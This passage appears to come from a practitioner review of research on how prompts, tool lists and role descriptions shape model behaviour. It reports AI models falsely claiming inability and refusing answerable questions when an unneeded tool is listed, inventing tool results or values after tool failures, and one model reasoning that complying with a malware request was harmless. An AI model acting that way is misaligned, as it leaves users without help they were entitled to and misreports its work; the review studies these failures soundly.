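| Lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough | 39.9% |
| Lowered it by 0.1 or less | 32.9% |
| Raised it | 27.2% |

The last row shows the priming that people worry about, where naming the word makes the model more likely to use it. Priming also happened in 12.8% of successes. Among the failures, it was typical of prompts where the model was already unlikely to use the word, but few such prompts failed (62 of 1,004). Naming the word is therefore a risk, though most failures came from weak or negligible suppression. These results cover one fairly small model and one-word answers.

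Models can also repeat text from their context when the prompt doesn't forbid anything. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that call outside programs. When the transcript contained a failed call and its error message, the models repeated that exact call on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the transcript, regardless of the message that followed it.

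### Text after the ban, and other ways to forbid

System prompts are often long, so hundreds of words may separate a ban near the top from the answer. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested the effect of such a gap on nine open models, using 5,000 prompts of the form "Do not mention X" followed by up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. They report that the forbidden word "rebounds", or becomes more likely. The rebound was strongest when the distracting text was on the same topic, weaker when it was grammatical filler, and weakest when it repeated the surrounding content without naming the word. One of the largest models, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no rebound.

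Their main measure makes the result hard to interpret. It compares the word's probability after a given amount of text with its probability in the same model after the longest texts. A word that appeared twenty tokens ago is probably more likely than one that appeared a thousand tokens ago, whether the writer banned it or just mentioned it. The measure also has to return to about zero at the longest texts, which is hard to square with the claim that rebound gets stronger as the text gets longer. And several of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, were never trained to follow instructions. Mann and colleagues trace the rebound to a few attention heads (separate units within the attention part) in the middle layers, whereas Rana found the decisive difference in late layers, mostly in the feed-forward part. Both could be right about their own case, since the models and tasks differ, but there isn't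 yet a general account of why bans fail.

The Taboo experiment in *Don't Say It!* compares naming the forbidden words in the prompt with two methods that don't depend on the model following an instruction. One sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero during *decoding*, the step that picks each token. The other pushes the model's internal state away from the concepts behind the forbidden words, which the prompt never mentions. The first column of figures is for one model, Gemma-3-4B, and the second pools the models tested with each method.

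| Method | Acceptable descriptions | Target word guessed by people |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | – |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% | 23.4% |
| Ban in decoding | up to 98.5% | 38.1% |
| Internal intervention | 55.7% | 31.0% |

The method that never names the forbidden words was far less reliable than the prompt, which suggests that naming them does no serious harm. But people found the prompted descriptions the hardest to guess from, and the researchers suspect that a model told to avoid certain words becomes overcautious and vague. A developer who checks only whether the model obeyed the ban would miss this problem. Blocking tokens also has drawbacks. One card forbids the Italian phrase "per la miseria", which contains the words for "for" and "the", so the simplest version of the filter blocked 2,171 tokens.

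### From forbidden words to denied abilities

The prompts in these experiments all forbid words rather than deny an ability. "Do not use the word 'Paris'" covers one output, which a program can check for. "You cannot read French" is a claim about a skill that affects thousands of possible outputs, and a model can translate a French letter into English without using the word "French". So the priming that Rana measured doesn't imply that denying an ability makes the model better at it, or more inclined to use it.

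Priming could still make the model bring up French when nobody asked. Willison remarks that models tend to talk about what is in their system prompts, because these are often much longer than the user's message. The Claude 4 prompt includes the result of the 2024 US presidential election, followed by a statement that Claude does not mention it unless it is relevant. If a help-desk assistant's prompt says it can't read French, and the assistant starts telling English-speaking customers this, the prompt may need a similar statement.

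The finding most likely to carry over is that a strong default is hard to suppress. The request "Translate this letter" leaves little doubt about what a helpful answer looks like, so the denial may well fail more often there than when a customer pastes in a French phrase without comment. A developer can test this prediction by running the four-prompt comparison on both kinds of message.

Stated rules affect current models. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that the safety instructions in its chat application's system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, compared with using no system prompt. But rules about conduct are closer to an instruction such as "Do not read French" than to a claim about ability such as "You cannot read French".

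### Telling a model that it is good or bad at something

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, tested praise and criticism directly. They borrowed the idea of *self-efficacy* from psychology, where it means a person's belief that they can carry out a task. They wrote one encouraging, one provocative and one critical sentence for each of six topics, such as accuracy, helpfulness and competence. For accuracy, these were "Your correct answer is much appreciated!", "Show me the right answer." and "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes." They added each of the 18 sentences to the prompts for 23 tasks, from making nouns plural to multi-step arithmetic, and tested them on three models that are now old: GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna.

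These are the average scores on the nine harder tasks.

| Model | No added sentence | Encouraging | Provocative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6 | 60.0 | 58.4 | 58.5 |
| LLaMA 2 | 23.6 | 26.3 | 27.0 | 26.3 |
| Vicuna | 22.7 | 24.9 | 24.2 | 24.6 |

Every kind of sentence, including criticism, raised every average. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that models respond to persuasion somewhat as people do, but they didn't test a neutral sentence of similar length. Since praise and criticism both helped, the simplest explanation is that the content of the sentence doesn't matter much and that adding any sentence of this kind changes the results a little.

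Much of GPT-3.5's gain also comes from one task, tracking seven objects as people swap them. Its score on that task rose from 20.4 to between 33.4 and 41.0, depending on the kind of sentence. Without that task, the average gain from criticism falls from 1.9 points to 0.1, the gain from encouragement falls from 3.4 to 2.2, and provocation lowers the average score by 0.6.

Chen and colleagues also grouped all 23 tasks by each model's original score, without any added sentence. LLaMA 2 and Vicuna gained most in the middle group, where original scores were between 60% and 85%. Criticism raised their scores there by 8.0 and 4.1 points, and encouragement by 6.5 and 5.8. GPT-3.5 gained most on the tasks where its original scores were lowest, with 2.2 points from criticism and 3.3 from encouragement, compared with 0.3 and 2.5 in the middle group. The researchers liken the pattern in LLaMA 2 and Vicuna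 to the way people learn most from tasks that challenge them. But the middle group contained only four tasks for each of those two models, so a large change on one task could produce the pattern.

The critical sentence about competence is the closest of the 18 to "you are bad at this." It was among the most effective for LLaMA 2 and the least effective for Vicuna. GPT-3.5's ratings of its own self-efficacy stayed fairly steady under encouragement but fell under some of the provocative and critical sentences, even though average accuracy under criticism did not fall. A critical sentence can apparently lower self-report without lowering expressed performance. In some transcripts, GPT-3.5 responded to criticism on hard tasks by analysing the problem without giving a final answer. If that became common, it would lower the score without any loss of skill.

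Criticizing a particular answer differs from stating a limit because it gives the model information. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), small models improved slightly and inconsistently when they were told their last answer was incorrect and had to answer again. Part of the improvement was trivial, because telling a model that "yes" is wrong on a yes-or-no question reveals the answer.

An informal experiment posted on a forum tested the opposite of a stated limit by telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it was superintelligent. The person who ran it spent about four days on it and warned readers not to take the results too seriously. In 30 text adventure games, the prompt made no statistically significant difference to how ruthlessly the model played. Given 400 harmful requests, the "superintelligent" version refused more often. One transcript suggests a possible reason: the ordinary version complied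 with a request for malware after reasoning that it wasn't clever enough to write any that could evade detection, so complying would do no harm. Understating a model's abilities may therefore make it less careful, but the experimenter picked that transcript because it was interesting, so it doesn't show how often the model reasons this way. The experiment didn't measure whether the prompt made the model better at anything.

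No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how a recent model's skill changes when the prompt says "you are bad at X" or "you are a weaker model" instead of something neutral. Two related results suggest that the effect would be small. In the school-exam benchmark described earlier, a description of what a pupil doesn't know lowered accuracy on questions beyond the pupil's level by at most 0.025. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, gave models a questionnaire in which each reply expressed a belief about oneself, such as being incapable. Describing a persona with that belief in the prompt shifted the models' choices towards matching replies. But the shift fell from 0.28 to 0.02 on the researchers' scale once they allowed for how similar the wording of the replies was, which suggests the models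 were mostly matching words. The effect of training on examples survived the same check.

### Drafting an explicit limit

The best-supported advice is to tell the model what to do when it reaches the limit. In the school-exam benchmark, instructing models to return "idk" lowered accuracy on questions beyond the role by more than 0.4 in two of the three models, where the description alone had barely changed it. Zhan and colleagues' results support stating the desired output plainly, whether or not the sentence contains a negative. So "Reply only to letters in English, and forward all others to the translation desk" is probably a better rule than "Never deal with letters that aren't in English."

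The same approach works for some weaknesses. Willison points out that Anthropic dealt with Claude 3.7's poor counting by instructing it in the prompt to number each letter or word before answering. The prompt also included a procedure for classic puzzles with altered details. Anthropic dropped both for Claude 4. When Willison tried the new Sonnet model, it counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly but got an altered riddle wrong, and restoring the old puzzle instruction didn't help. A procedure can help a model make better use of a skill it has, but it can't be relied on to supply a missing one.

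Naming the limit only once is a reasonable default, though the evidence for it is weaker. Rana's results show that naming a forbidden word sometimes backfires, and suggest replacing "Do not say Paris" with something like "Do not mention any cities", but Rana hasn't tested such alternatives. The Taboo results show that naming the words usually works well. Anthropic repeats instructions when it wants to suppress a strong habit. The Claude 4 prompt discourages unnecessary lists in several places, and its web search instructions repeatedly warn against copying copyrighted text. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of one mention with several for a denied ability. A developer can start with one mention and add a reminder if tests show that the model doesn't consistently follow the limit.

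The scope of a limit matters because the same model often runs in different set-ups. Anthropic's *System prompts* page publishes the core prompts for the Claude apps. It says that these prompts don't apply to developers who use the model directly, and that the version shown for current models is used in some chats with web search turned off. When Willison asked Claude in September 2026 about a rule missing from that page, Claude listed further blocks that the app adds when certain features are on, including notes on memory and tools for searching past chats. In that set-up, "You cannot remember anything" would contradict a later part of the same prompt. Limits also go out of date. Willison reports that Anthropic removed its passage about the US president from the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extends to January 2026.

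Finally, the prompt should make clear whether the limit is a fact or a rule. This advice rests mostly on the difference between describing and instructing in the school-exam benchmark, and also on the practical point that the model has to explain the limit to users. If a prompt says "You cannot read French" when the limit is a company policy, an assistant that repeats it will misinform customers about what it can do. Writing "Our policy is to answer only letters in English" lets the assistant give customers the true reason.

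The sentence about unhappy users in the Claude 4 prompt of May 2025, which Willison quotes, is a good example of most of these choices. It tells Claude to say that it won't remember or learn from the chat, and that the user can press the thumbs-down button to send Anthropic feedback. The sentence states the limit as a fact, applies it to the current conversation, and gives the user something to do instead. A developer could state the limit on the French translator's tools in the same way: "You have no dictionary tool in this chat. If a customer asks what a word means, explain it from your own knowledge and mention that you haven't looked it up."

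## Limits that a prompt implies through tools and job descriptions

A prompt can lower a model's performance even if it never forbids an answer or says that the model lacks knowledge. For example, a developer might give an assistant a tool for looking up current weather conditions, then find that the assistant stops answering general questions about weather that it used to get right.

### Listing a tool that the question doesn't need

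*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 500 pairs of questions in ten domains, including weather, geography and translation. Each domain has one tool. The first question in a pair calls for the tool, such as "What is the current weather in Paris?" The second is on the same subject but needs only general knowledge, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. The researchers wanted each general question to have one checkable answer that the tool couldn't supply. In the translation domain, where the tool translates phrases, one general question is "What language is spoken in France?"

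They tested six models under four conditions:

- the tool question, with the tool available
- the general question, with no tool
- the general question, with the unneeded tool available
- the general question with the tool available, after the model had already used the tool earlier in the conversation

The prompt didn't tell the models whether to use the tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the six models, judged whether each final answer was correct. The models answered 98.2% of the general questions correctly without a tool, but only 63.5% with the unneeded tool available.

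| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool | Called the unneeded tool | Correct, after earlier tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 63.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 94.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 65.2% |

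In one example, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool. With the weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information, a false claim of inability because it had answered correctly without the tool.

Unnecessary tool calls can't explain most of Flash-Lite's failures. It called the tool in 39 of its 500 trials but got 383 wrong, so at least 344 failures happened without a call. Likewise, at least 106 of Flash's 203 failures and at least 42 of Pro's 172 happened without one. Llama called the tool in 380 trials and failed in 310, so the calls could account for all of its failures. Grok made 80 unnecessary calls and still answered every question. A benchmark that only checks whether a model avoids calling an irrelevant tool would give Flash-Lite a good score, even though it failed to answer about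 three questions in four.

Some models have the opposite problem and call tools too readily. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes the development of a small Tamil language model. One version called a tool, such as a Wikipedia search for "hi", for 176 of 209 opening messages that didn't need one.

After using the tool for its proper purpose, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 correct answers they had lost when the tool became available, but they lost 232 others that they had still answered correctly at that point. Flash's score fell by only 3.4 points between the two conditions, although it recovered 64 answers and lost 81. Some of these changes are probably random, because Paturi and colleagues asked each question only once per condition.

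Drops of 34 to 76 points are too large to be chance, but the one-point changes for GPT-OSS and Grok could be. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have released newer ones. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on 2026 models, so a developer can't assume that a current model has this problem, or that it doesn't.

### Telling the model that the tool is optional

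Paturi and colleagues then added a four-sentence instruction, which they call a "one-sentence" instruction. The first two sentences describe the tools as optional sources of narrow information and state that having them "does not limit your general knowledge" or the kinds of questions the model may answer. The other two tell the model to use a tool only when the question requires it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge instead of refusing. With this instruction, the share of correct answers to general questions rose from 63.5% to 88.0% across the six models.

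The text also affected the questions that did need the tool. Each cell gives the figure without the added text, then with it.

| Model | General questions correct | Needed tool called | Tool questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4% → 64.4% | 85.8% → 90.0% | 78.8% → 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4% → 93.8% | 99.2% → 97.4% | 98.6% → 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6% → 93.4% | 98.2% → 98.6% | 95.4% → 86.8% |
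| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6% → 95.2% | 94.4% → 72.4% | 84.6% → 79.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0% → 97.6% | 99.6% → 89.8% | 86.0% → 85.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% → 83.6% | 100.0% → 99.6% | 35.0% → 87.2% |

For GPT-OSS, the text did more harm than good. The model gained 0.6 points on general questions, where it had little room to improve, and stopped calling the tool in about a fifth of the cases that needed it. Pro gained 27.8 points on general questions but lost 8.6 on tool questions. It called the tool as often as before, so something other than missed calls must have caused the loss. Llama improved greatly on tool questions. It was already calling the tool every time, so a mistaken idea about the tool's scope can't easily explain the improvement. The text may have helped it use the results.

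A developer should therefore add such a text only after finding that the model needs it. The text also doesn't always solve the problem completely, as Flash-Lite still missed more than a third of the general questions with it.

### A mistaken inference or a trained habit

Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat the scope of the tool as the limit of what they may answer. The tool description would then carry the same kind of implicature as the list of three languages. An assistant whose only listed tool looks up the weather is presumably there to look up the weather. The added text would work by cancelling that implicature, and Flash-Lite's reply about the anemometer fits this account. The tool description is also unlikely to simply interfere with the model's recall of facts, since so many answers were recovered.

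The results by domain are less clear. The researchers observe that scores fell most where the tool's function was closest to the general question. With a tool for definite integrals, the median model answered only 37% of questions about indefinite integrals. But the median was highest, at 91%, for questions about measurement, and "How many metres are in one kilometre?" is very close to a unit converter's function. A unit converter could answer that question, so tool calls may have produced some of the correct answers in that domain.

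Training is another possible explanation. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, describe a method for generating conversations that teach models to use tools. They encouraged the generating model to include cases where the assistant refuses a request beyond its capabilities. A model trained on many such conversations might learn to refuse whatever its tools don't cover, without inferring anything from the prompt. There is no evidence that the six models learned from this kind of data, but differences in training would help explain why three Gemini models lost so many answers while GPT-OSS and Grok lost almost none.

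Adding this text doesn't show which explanation is right, because it ends by telling the model to answer instead of refusing. That instruction could override a trained habit or correct a mistaken inference. A better test would use only the first two sentences, which describe the tools without giving an order. The difference could matter, as it did in the school-exam benchmark.

Another useful experiment would list a tool unrelated to the question, such as a currency converter when the user asks about the weather. If models infer that the assistant should only help with tasks its tools cover, the converter should suppress answers about the weather at least as much as a weather tool does. If a weather tool instead interferes because models mistake a general question for a request to use it, the converter should interfere less.

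It is also uncertain how well models draw implicatures in general. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with people on several types of implicature. Gemma 3 27B and people both recognised all the scalar implicatures, the simplest type, where "some" suggests "not all". Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.94 on implicatures that depend on how sentences relate to each other, slightly above the human score of 0.90. But models tended to do worse on conversational implicatures, and on examples from natural text every model except Llama scored below chance.

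Even the perfect scores are doubtful evidence of inference. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also got every scalar item right when the researchers removed the utterance that was supposed to carry the implicature, so they could evidently choose the expected answer from the item's setup. The inference from a tool list depends on the situation, as conversational implicatures do, so it is probably one of the types that are harder for models. Training on human text or tool-use examples could still lead a model to refuse as if it had drawn the inference.

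### Limits from a job description or a topic

A job description such as "You are a help-desk assistant for English-speaking customers" might suppress answers in the same way, but there is less evidence about it. Naming a role barely affected overall accuracy in the school-exam benchmark, but those roles didn't imply that answering the questions was someone else's job. The help-desk description does imply that dealing with a French letter is someone else's job, so the exam results don't show that the description is harmless.

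*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes a commercial chatbot that readily analysed other companies but gave answers such as "this functionality is not available" when asked about its own provider. Lee calls this *learned incapacity*, by analogy with learned helplessness in psychology, where people or animals stop trying after repeated experiences they couldn't control. In Lee's account, training that penalises certain answers leaves the model able to give them but inclined to claim that it can't.

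The evidence comes from one 86-turn conversation in Korean. Lee held the conversation, selected it because it contained such refusals, and classified the chatbot's replies himself. After he repeatedly pressed the chatbot about its contradictions, it called its behaviour "an obvious inconsistency", but this admission is weak evidence because chatbots often agree with insistent users. Refusals became more common as the conversation went on, which Lee links to accumulated pressure. Questions about sensitive subjects also accumulated, so the subject alone could explain the increase.

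The comparison between topics is also loose. Lee's examples of normal performance include an analysis of the Korean market for AI recruitment services, whereas the refusals concern topics such as the provider's motives and internal rules. The chatbot's statement that it couldn't access internal documents may well have been true. A hidden system prompt could also have contained an explicit rule about discussing the provider, in which case the limit was neither learned in training nor implied.

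The conversation shows that a chatbot can give inconsistent reasons for refusing, but not how often this happens or why. Lee presents the study as a method for auditing chatbots and leaves those questions to later work. A fairer test would be to ask the same question about the provider and about several comparable companies, in separate conversations, and count how often the chatbot says it can't answer.

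### Claiming tools that don't exist

Models also make the opposite mistake and claim abilities that their set-up doesn't give them. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests this with requests based on 296 tools. In one task, the user asks the model to use a named tool, but the system prompt lists no tools. In the other, the user describes a job that requires a particular tool, but the prompt lists only an irrelevant one. In both cases, the model should point out that the necessary tool is missing. Qwen2.5-7B, asked to find a restaurant's address with a tool it didn't have, claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

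This table compares ordinary models with versions trained to reason at length before answering. Each cell gives the error rate for the ordinary version, then the reasoning version.

| Model family | No tools listed | Only an irrelevant tool listed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-671B | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
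| Kimi-K2 | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

The reasoning versions did worse in every case, although these models are now dated too. In a more controlled comparison, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools by rewarding successful results. When the training required the model to reason before each call, its error rate when no tools were listed rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. Without the reasoning step, it rose only to 41.4%.

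Besides invented tools, these rates include direct answers that mentioned no tool. The judge counted those as errors because the researchers had chosen requests that no model could answer from its own knowledge. The prompts also push the models toward using a tool. A user who writes "Please use the get_restaurant_address tool" implies that the tool exists, and the prompt with the irrelevant tool includes general instructions for calling functions. The results therefore partly measure how easily a prompt misleads a model by implying an ability it lacks.

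Explicitly telling the model trained with the reasoning step not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide helped little. Its error rate fell from 90.2% to 87.5% with no tools listed, and from 100% to 98.9% with only an irrelevant tool listed. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses brought the rates down to 55.8% and 71.4%, but lowered the model's score on ordinary tool-use tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. The rule might work better in a model with a weaker habit of calling tools, but it was tested only on this one.

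An invented tool is especially easy to overlook when it appears as a friendly offer at the end of a correct answer. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) label an answer "missing tool" when it claims or offers an action that no available tool can perform, such as booking a table or sending a message. They collected answers from four small open models that had just received a correct tool result. Of the 2,155 answers they classed as faulty, 23.3% had this problem, but that doesn't show how often it occurs across all answers.

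General-purpose models weren't very good at spotting the false offers. Three of them, including GPT-4o, scored about 59 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, while a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task scored about 95. A developer who uses a model to check transcripts should at least give it a list of the assistant's tools, because "I can book that for you" is false only if the assistant can't make bookings.

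### Inventing a value or a limit when a tool fails

A model may also have a tool that returns nothing useful. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), by the same six researchers who tested unneeded tools, examines what models then tell users. The researchers wrote 1,024 requests for values that only an internal system could supply, such as the balance of a made-up bank account. The model had to call the relevant tool, which always returned an error or unusable data.

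An honest response reports that the tool failed. The researchers counted two kinds of response as dishonest. One gives the user a value that the tool never supplied, or passes on corrupted text as if it were the answer. The other gives no value and offers a false reason, such as "I am not able to access account balances", when the tool exists to do that.

When a prompt told Gemini 2.5 Flash to base its answers on the tool's results, 14.10% of its responses were dishonest. Nearly all of these gave a made-up value. Only about one of the 688 responses counted in the main result invented a limit. When the prompt had no instruction about tool results, 1.74% of responses did so. For this model, false claims of inability are a minor problem here compared with made-up answers.

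The model's honesty depended most on whether the tool reported its failure. When the tool returned an error status, the model was honest every time under the first prompt. When it returned a status of "ok" with the value blacked out, 45.3% of responses were dishonest. The model evidently had trouble inferring a failure that its input didn't state.

The most effective remedy made the model state whether retrieval had succeeded. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to begin every answer with either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and to choose the second if the tool hadn't returned a usable value. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 requests, 92 went from a dishonest response to an honest one, and one went the other way. With two other instructions, which asked the model to check the result but gave it no failure status to report, 4.51% and 6.54%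 of responses were dishonest. The most effective instruction also listed what counts as a failure, including empty results and unreadable text, so the status line may not account for all of the improvement.

The same addition helped with prompts from three existing frameworks for AI agents, though less completely. With the prompt from one of them, CrewAI, dishonest responses fell from 28.29% to 6.09%. The line is also a useful warning sign. When a response declared a failure, its explanation was honest more than 99% of the time, but nearly half of the responses without the declaration made up an answer.

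Every tool call in the benchmark failed, so these results don't show whether the instruction also makes models report failures when the tool has worked. Developers who adopt the instruction should also test it on tool calls that succeed.

The study also shows that a model acting as judge can mistake true claims of inability for false ones. In 336 of the 1,024 cases, the request was for something the tool wasn't designed to supply, so a response that said so was accurate. The judge often marked such responses as dishonest anyway. A person checked ten of these verdicts and found all ten wrong, and the researchers left all 336 cases out of their main results.

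### Checking a prompt piece by piece

A developer can look for implied limits by running the same questions with and without each role line and tool. Suppose the help-desk assistant has one role line and three tools, which look up orders, issue refunds and track deliveries. The developer could check it as follows.

1. Write four sets of requests. The first needs no tool and includes some French letters. The second needs the tools. The third asks for something that no tool can do, such as booking a courier. The fourth needs a tool that the developer has set to return unusable data.
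2. Run the first set with the full prompt and with a bare prompt that contains neither the role line nor the tools. Run the bare version twice, like the neutral prompt in the four-prompt test.
3. Remove one part of the full prompt at a time and run the first set again. Then go back to the bare prompt and add one part at a time.
4. Run the other three sets with the full prompt.
5. Mark the answers as in the four-prompt test, and also record what reason the model gives for declining and whether it calls a tool. Give whoever marks the answers the list of tools that the model had.
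6. If one part lowers the scores, add a sentence that removes the implied limit, and run all four sets again.

Step 3 both removes parts from the full prompt and adds them to the bare one, because either test alone can miss a problem. Suppose the role line and the order tool are each enough to make the assistant turn away French letters. Removing only one changes nothing because the other is still there, but adding each separately to the bare prompt reveals both. If the assistant refuses only when the two are together, adding them one at a time finds nothing, but removing either one makes it answer again.

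With four parts, this takes ten versions of the prompt: the full one, the bare one, four that each remove a different part from the full one, and four that each add a different part to the bare one. Testing every combination would take sixteen, which is still manageable, but the number doubles with each extra part.

For the help desk, the sentence in step 6 might be "Your tools are only for orders, refunds and deliveries, and you can answer other customer questions, including questions about letters in French, from your own knowledge." It names the ability the developer wants to restore and makes clear what the tools are for. The developer can then use the second set of requests to check whether the assistant still looks up an order when a customer asks where it is, and the third set to check whether it has started offering to book couriers.

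## Telling a model what it does not know

Some uses of a model depend on its not knowing something. Market researchers ask models to play survey respondents who have never heard of a product. Analysts test a model's forecasts on past events whose outcomes may have been in its training data. A simulated pupil is of little use if it answers too well. A prompt cannot delete the model's knowledge, so the developer has to limit its effect on the answers. The prompt can state that a persona has never heard of something or describe a person who presumably hasn't, which makes knowledge a good subject for comparing explicit and implied limits.

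### Rating a real product and an invented twin

*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* reports an experiment with both kinds of prompt. The researchers wrote 18 profiles of people with little relevant knowledge, three for each of six survey topics: supplements, skincare, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. A profile alone only implies that the person won't know an obscure item. In one version, the prompt also said that the persona had never heard of the item. The persona then rated the item from 1 to 7, for example on how safe a chemical is for use around the home.

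Ratings have no correct answer, so a single rating can't reveal *knowledge leakage*, in which knowledge that the persona should lack affects the model's answer. The researchers therefore paired each real item with a fabricated twin, an invented name that resembles the real one and suggests the same kind of thing. The twin of "Psyllium husk" is "Psyllyer humb". Of 1,158 candidate twins, the researchers discarded 697 because at least one model in the study claimed to recognise them. They analysed 178 pairs. The documented facts are favourable for 88 of the real items and unfavourable for 90.

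The measure is the average, over all pairs, of

rating of the real item − rating of its twin

The same persona rates both under the same instructions, so a general tendency to give high ratings cancels out. If the persona's ignorance fully determined the ratings, and the twins were a fair match, the average difference would be about zero. The researchers collected 145,560 ratings from five models, two in the Gemini 3.5 family and three in the GPT-5.6 family.

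When the prompt contained only the profile, the personas claimed to recognise 14.3% of the favourable real items, 4.9% of the unfavourable ones and none of the twins. The researchers separately tested how the explicit sentence affected such claims, using 24 real items and two of the models. Neither model claimed to know a real item in any of the 96 questions. The true rate could still be about 3%, or more if answers about the same item tend to agree. The test is also easy, because the model only has to repeat information from the prompt.

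However, even with the explicit sentence, the personas rated favourable real items 0.324 points above their twins. The gap ranged from 0.188 to 0.407 across models, and 72 of the 88 items scored higher than their twins. In the other two versions of the experiment, the researchers asked the persona whether it knew the item, either before or after the rating, and kept only the trials in which it said no.

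| Basis for treating the persona as ignorant | Trials kept | Gap, favourable items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the prompt | All | 0.324 | 0.243 to 0.407 |
| Persona's own "no", before the rating | Only "no" | 0.391 | 0.305 to 0.479 |
| Persona's own "no", after the rating | Only "no" | 0.467 | 0.361 to 0.576 |

The table doesn't support a simple ranking, even though the explicit sentence seems to work best. The intervals overlap, and the researchers don't report a pair-by-pair comparison, which could be more precise. The rows also include different sets of trials. Dropping the claims of recognition removed about one in seven ratings of favourable real items but none of the twins' ratings, so the last two rows give less weight to the items that the models know best.

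A fairer comparison would keep every trial. For the version that asked about recognition after the rating, the researchers report unfiltered averages of 3.89 for the real items and 3.37 for the twins, a gap of 0.52. Nothing before those ratings said that the persona didn't know the item, so the limit was only implied. With the explicit sentence, the gap was 0.324, which is more than a third smaller. The paper gives no interval for this reduction, so it is only suggestive. Even if the reduction is real, well over half of the gap remained.

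### Knowing the facts, or just recognising a real name

For unfavourable items, the average gap under the explicit sentence was only 0.077, and its interval included zero. This average combines effects in opposite directions, so it does not show that nothing leaked. The personas rated harmful household chemicals below their twins and brands with bad records above theirs.

The researchers separate two possible effects. A model might favour any item that seems real, whatever its record, or it might respond to what the record says. If d₊ is the gap for favourable items and d₋ the gap for unfavourable ones, then

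F = (d₊ + d₋) / 2  and  S = (d₊ − d₋) / 2

F is the part shared by both kinds of item, and S is the part that depends on whether the facts are good or bad.

| Topic | d₊ | d₋ | F | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | 0.285 | −0.565 | −0.140 | 0.425 |
| Food additives | 0.505 | −0.153 | 0.176 | 0.329 |
| Skincare | 0.315 | 0.162 | 0.238 | 0.077 |
| Supplements | 0.328 | 0.184 | 0.256 | 0.072 |
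| Brands | 0.505 | 0.631 | 0.568 | −0.063 |
| Civic organisations | 0.052 | 0.244 | 0.148 | −0.096 |

S dominates when the question is how safe a chemical is, which is almost directly about the documented hazard. When the question is about buying from a company, the link is less direct and F dominates, perhaps because a real company seems a better choice than a name that belongs to no company. The formulas assume that familiarity helps good and bad items equally and that good and bad facts have equally strong effects. The researchers grouped the topics by question type only after seeing that the result was near zero, and each topic had its own question, so the difference could come from the topic rather than the question type.

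Using twins doesn't rule out that the models inferred something from the names alone. "Husk" is an English word that suggests a plant product, while "humb" means nothing. The researchers tried to match the names on length in tokens, but missed their own target over the whole set of candidates. The invented names also carried hints about quality. With no persona, the models rated twins of favourable items 0.791 points above twins of unfavourable ones. The researchers screened the twins by asking the same models whether they recognised them, so a twin could have passed because a model wrongly denied knowing it.

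The study also has no human comparison. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to psyllyer humb. The experiment therefore shows that the sentence didn't make the models treat real and invented items alike, but it doesn't show how far the models' ratings are from those of uninformed people.

### Answering as of an earlier date

A *prompted knowledge cutoff* is an instruction to answer as if nothing after a given date were known. Such an instruction covers far more than one product, and the model has to work out for itself which of its knowledge is too recent. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built three sets of questions to test such instructions on DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o. One of their two prompts tells the model that its memory ends on 31 December of the year before the cutoff, and that it must assume it never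 learned anything later.

| Test | Question and cutoff | Answer without the cutoff | Answer that fits the cutoff | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Who is the US president? (2022) | Donald Trump | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| Semantic | What does "TikTok" mean? (about 2010) | A video platform | The sound of a clock | 70.0% |
| Counterfactual | In which year were the Tokyo Olympics held? (2018) | 2021 | 2020 | 19.2% |

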